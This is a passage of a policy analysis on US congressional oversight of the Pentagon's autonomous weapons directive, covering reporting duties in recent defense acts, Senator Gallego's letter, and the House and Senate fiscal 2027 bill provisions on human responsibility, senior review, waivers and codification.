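| Law | Trigger | Deadline | What Congress receives | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | A change to the directive | 30 days after the change | A description of the change and the reasons for it | Not specified in published summaries |
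| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | None; the report is regular | Every year through 31 December 2029 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Not specified in published summaries |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act | A waiver under the directive | 30 days after the waiver | The weapon, the reasons and the expected duration | Unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary |

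The Congressional Research Service describes section 251 as requiring a notification, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, describes it as requiring a briefing. Either way, the Pentagon has until 30 days after a change to tell Congress, so Congress gets no chance to object before a new directive takes effect.

Waivers work the same way, and the delay could matter a great deal in a short war. The watchdog group Airwars, cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of US and Israeli strikes on Iran. If the Deputy Secretary waived a weapon's review on the first day of such a campaign, Congress might not receive notice until the campaign was three-quarters over.

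The yearly report should show the committees which weapons officials have approved, information the Pentagon refuses to give reporters. Congress passed that requirement in December 2024, so the committees should have received at least one report by now. No report or notice under any of the three laws is publicly known. For the two notices this means little, because a year without changes or waivers would produce none. But the yearly report is due even if officials approved nothing, so a committee member could resolve some of the uncertainty by confirming that it arrived. Even an unclassified notice may not be public, because the Pentagon sends it to the committees, which decide whether to release it.

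Some important decisions fall outside all three duties. A service does not have to tell Congress when it decides that its attack drone is semi-autonomous and needs no review, and the drone would presumably not appear in a report on autonomous weapons. Section 251 covers changes to the directive itself. If the overdue update moved the review steps into a lower-ranking instruction, the Pentagon would have to report the move, but perhaps not later changes to the instruction, such as a cut in the number of approvers.

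Basumallik and colleagues point out another gap. The Pentagon must give a waiver's expected duration, but section 1061 does not require a second notice if the waiver lasts longer. They propose that Congress require one, along with regular updates on waivers with no end date. This change would be easy to make and would not delay any weapon. Without it, a waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly reports, and an emergency measure could become permanent without the committees noticing.

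### Senator Gallego's letter

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, tried to learn about the update before it appeared. On 12 June 2026, a week after President Trump ordered it, Gallego wrote to Hegseth with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or from AI that recommends targets?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous-weapon incidents to undermine US access to allied territory?
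- How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate weapons into causing such incidents?
- What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Has it briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often does it do so?
- Which civilian-harm staff handle the risks from these weapons and from targeting software, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have any of its own?

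Gallego's main argument is strategic. American forces overseas depend on bases and overflight rights that other governments can withdraw, and a government might restrict both if a hastily fielded weapon killed its civilians. An enemy would then have a reason to trick the weapon into such a mistake, even if it brought no advantage on the battlefield. Commanders who care mainly about winning therefore have a reason to want slow, careful testing.

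The letter does not ask whether the update will keep senior review or which weapons have been through that review. The question about briefing allies comes closest, because a full answer would show whether the Pentagon keeps autonomous weapons on allied territory. But Patriot air-defense batteries also have automatic modes, so a "yes" alone would reveal little about attack weapons.

Hegseth is not publicly known to have replied, though the Pentagon may have answered privately. A letter from one senator, unlike the three statutes, creates no legal duty to respond.

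### What the fiscal 2027 bills would change

The House and Senate committee versions of the fiscal 2027 defense bill both address the directive. The House version would require the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy and lists subjects to cover, while the Senate version sets out much of the policy in the bill itself.

| | House text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Main provision | Section 1524 | Section 1647 |
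| Human role | The Pentagon must write rules on human responsibility and intervention | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Senior review | Not among the listed subjects | Becomes law |
| Testing | The Pentagon must write requirements | The law sets criteria, and DOT&E checks performance |
| Failures | A reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, under section 1502 | A repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
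| AI that helps choose targets | The updated policy must cover it | Covered |
| Waivers of the review | Not among the listed subjects | Not addressed |

**The House text** gives the Pentagon a year from enactment to write a new policy, compared with 90 days in NSPM-11. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the policy would need procedures to identify the people who authorize, supervise and terminate a use of force. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, sponsored the section. *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the House bill failed to strengthen human oversight. That criticism is a little harsh, since the Pentagon would have to write rules on the subject, but Hegseth would decide how strict they were and could apparently drop senior review and still comply.

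**The Senate text** largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and borrows heavily from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, according to Arms Control Today. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The Coons-Reed bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with continuous human oversight (Office of Sen. Coons, 2026). The committee kept the language about maximizing uses, so the text is hardly an attempt to stop autonomous weapons.

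Kelly contributed the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". According to the committee text quoted by Just Security, it means that a commander or operator can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system", can ensure that the system follows the law, and understands the setting in which it operates. Weapons would also need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

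The Senate text goes further than the 2023 directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that no one can stop after launch. Suppose a loitering munition flies into an area where the enemy jams all radio links, then hunts for tanks alone. Nobody can supervise it, intervene or call it back. On a strict reading, the Senate text would prohibit that weapon, although working without communications is one of the main reasons militaries want autonomy. The Pentagon could argue that the operator has the required ability for as long as the link lasts. Congress should settle this question before passing the text, because the answer may determine whether the law permits the attack drones the Pentagon most wants.

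The Senate text also bans three uses of AI and autonomy:

- launching or detonating a nuclear weapon
- certain kinds of domestic surveillance
- applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", in the words quoted by Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026)

The same three bans appear in a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat. Her bill would let the Secretary waive the ban on lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained person's. The committee left the waiver out, which makes the ban stricter but loses a useful benchmark. In early tests, according to Just Security, the Maven targeting software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, well short of Slotkin's standard given that human analysts scored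 84 percent. The committee's testing criteria, as published accounts describe them, require systems to work as expected against an adaptive enemy but set no comparable limit on errors.

Both bills would cover software that helps choose targets, which the directive mostly leaves out. The Senate text would have the Pentagon sort autonomous weapons and military AI into two tiers by risk, each with its own level of human judgment. If someone outside the service did the sorting, this could fix one of the directive's weak points, the unchecked claims of exemption. The sorting could also create a lot of work, because targeting programs change often.

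DOT&E would get part of that work despite its staff cuts. But the duty might also help the office. The Secretary must request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, so adding autonomous weapons to those duties would make the proposed budget cut harder to defend.

The incident repository may be the most useful addition. Engineers learn a lot from near misses, but the directive doesn't create a central place to record them. Engineers on other programs would want to know, for example, about the test in which an autonomous boat capsized its tow boat. But Just Security warns that the Senate proposals tend to track technical failures rather than civilian harm or operators who trust the software too much. If software recommends a wrong target and an officer approves it after a glance, the Pentagon might classify the case as human error and leave it out of the repository.

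Section 1653 would separately require regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. The committee also proposed a robotics and autonomous systems command, more than three months before Hegseth announced his own. The committee's version would train forces and develop doctrine, and its weapons would be used in operations through other combatant commands. If Congress combined the two plans, it could make the new command explicitly responsible for submitting weapons for senior review.

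Separately from the defense bill, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act on 17 July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), they wanted people to make the final decision on lethal force. The bill's wording is looser. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would be enough. The bill exempts missile defense. For its first five years, it would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. That might catch the AI's mistakes, but not outdated data that both sources share.

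### Where the bill stood in December 2026

No provision had survived or fallen by early December, as far as public reports show, because Congress had not agreed on a final text. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) follows the bills until late July:

| Date | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Committee approved its bill, 44–12 | Committee approved its bill, 18–9 |
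| 30 June | A first attempt to bring the bill to the floor failed, 198–224 | No action |
| 14 July | No action | A motion to limit debate on taking up the bill failed, 50–46 |
| 22 July | House passed its bill, 216–212 | No action |

CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats blocked the bill because they opposed the administration's handling of the war with Iran. The dispute was not about autonomous weapons, but it held up the strictest rules on them in either chamber's defense bill, most of which Democrats had written. The House complicated matters further by attaching an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. It also allowed votes on 320 amendments, so section 1524 may have changed since the committee wrote it.

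A senator moved to take up the Senate bill again on 27 July, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still listed that as the latest action on 1 September. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put safeguards in the bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging them to pass it without provisions that might hurt AI chipmakers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

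The bill could still become law despite the delay. Since fiscal 1977, Congress has enacted the yearly defense act 45 days into the fiscal year on average, around mid-November, but Just Security notes that the final votes typically come in December or January. The Senate committee's text could also become law without the full Senate first passing the committee's version. For fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2025, leaders of the two chambers negotiated a final act even though the full Senate had never passed its own version.

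In those negotiations, ideas in both bills probably have the best chance of surviving. Both bills would create some record of AI incidents, require human responsibility for the use of force, and extend policy to targeting software. Only the Senate bill would put senior review into law, so a compromise could easily drop it and keep an order to update the directive. In July, Just Security called it highly likely that at least some safeguards would become law, but those might not include senior review.

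### What a statute could and could not secure

If a statute required senior review, a secretary would need a vote in Congress to remove it, where a signature is enough now. A statute would also settle the doubt about whether Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the review, because the board has power to waive only "non-statutory requirements".

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat whose bill would bar most fully autonomous weapons, makes a broader case for legislation. She said the Pentagon was "moving toward deploying incredibly powerful AI technology without commonsense guardrails in place", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. She overstates the current problem, because the directive is a guardrail and is probably still in force. Her argument is better when applied to the future, because the officials the directive restrains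 can also rewrite it.

Senator Mike Rounds warned that policy in this field can be out of date within six months, which is a reason not to put too much detail in a law. Michael Horowitz's confidence that the military will put reliability first is another reason, because it suggests a statute would guard against a fairly small danger. But Horowitz was talking about the military, not the political leaders whom codification would restrain.

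The definition of an autonomous weapon system shows what Rounds's point could mean in practice. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Kelly, 2026) defines it as a system that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", almost exactly the directive's wording. The bill would carry over the directive's uncertainty about swarms that chase a scattered formation. The Pentagon could clear up that uncertainty in a directive within months. If the definition were law, the Pentagon could still issue guidance, but it could not change the wording to fit a new kind of weapon.

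Congress passes a defense act every year, so it could correct a bad definition sooner than it corrects most laws, but disputes over other issues can delay the act. An argument about Iran stopped the 2026 bill in the Senate, which would also have delayed a technical fix to the definition of a swarm.

Codification would not do much to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment" either. The Senate text adds requirements for supervision, ways to intervene, and training in how to question or override AI, but it does not settle how much time or information a person needs. The Pentagon's AI chief said in a court filing cited by Just Security that Maven had helped US forces deliver munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, an average of one every 173 seconds. Many officers were presumably working at once, so each may have had much longer, but the Senate text gives no way to tell whether 173 seconds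 would be enough. Its ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would therefore depend largely on what the Pentagon considered appropriate.

Waivers are the hardest problem. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text does not mention the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether the process would survive. An agency generally cannot set aside a statutory requirement unless Congress lets it, which suggests that the Deputy Secretary would lose the power to grant waivers. In an emergency, troops might then have to wait for six approvals, or officials might interpret an exemption too broadly to avoid them. If the Pentagon's lawyers instead concluded that the power had survived, the committees would still receive notices with classified annexes, but the public might learn nothing about the waivers. Congress could avoid both problems by including in the law a waiver that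 has a time limit and requires a short public notice.

The Coons-Reed bill also exempted weapons from the review if the Secretary judged them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, a person supervised them continuously, and Congress did not object after being notified. It is unclear from published accounts whether the committee text kept this exemption. If it did, the statute could exempt some supervised attack drones that the 2023 directive sends to senior review.

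Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of the directive into law while keeping some power to waive it, or let the new rules expire after one or two years so that lawmakers have to revisit them. An expiry date would help with obsolete definitions, but a deadlock like the one in 2026 could then end the legal protection without a vote, leaving only whatever directive the Pentagon had at the time.

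A narrower law looks safer. Congress could require the two rounds of approval, allow a limited waiver, and require the Pentagon to give notice before it weakens the review instead of 30 days afterward. The directive would still set the definitions and the details of testing. The law would also need to require someone outside the military services to check their claims that a system is exempt.
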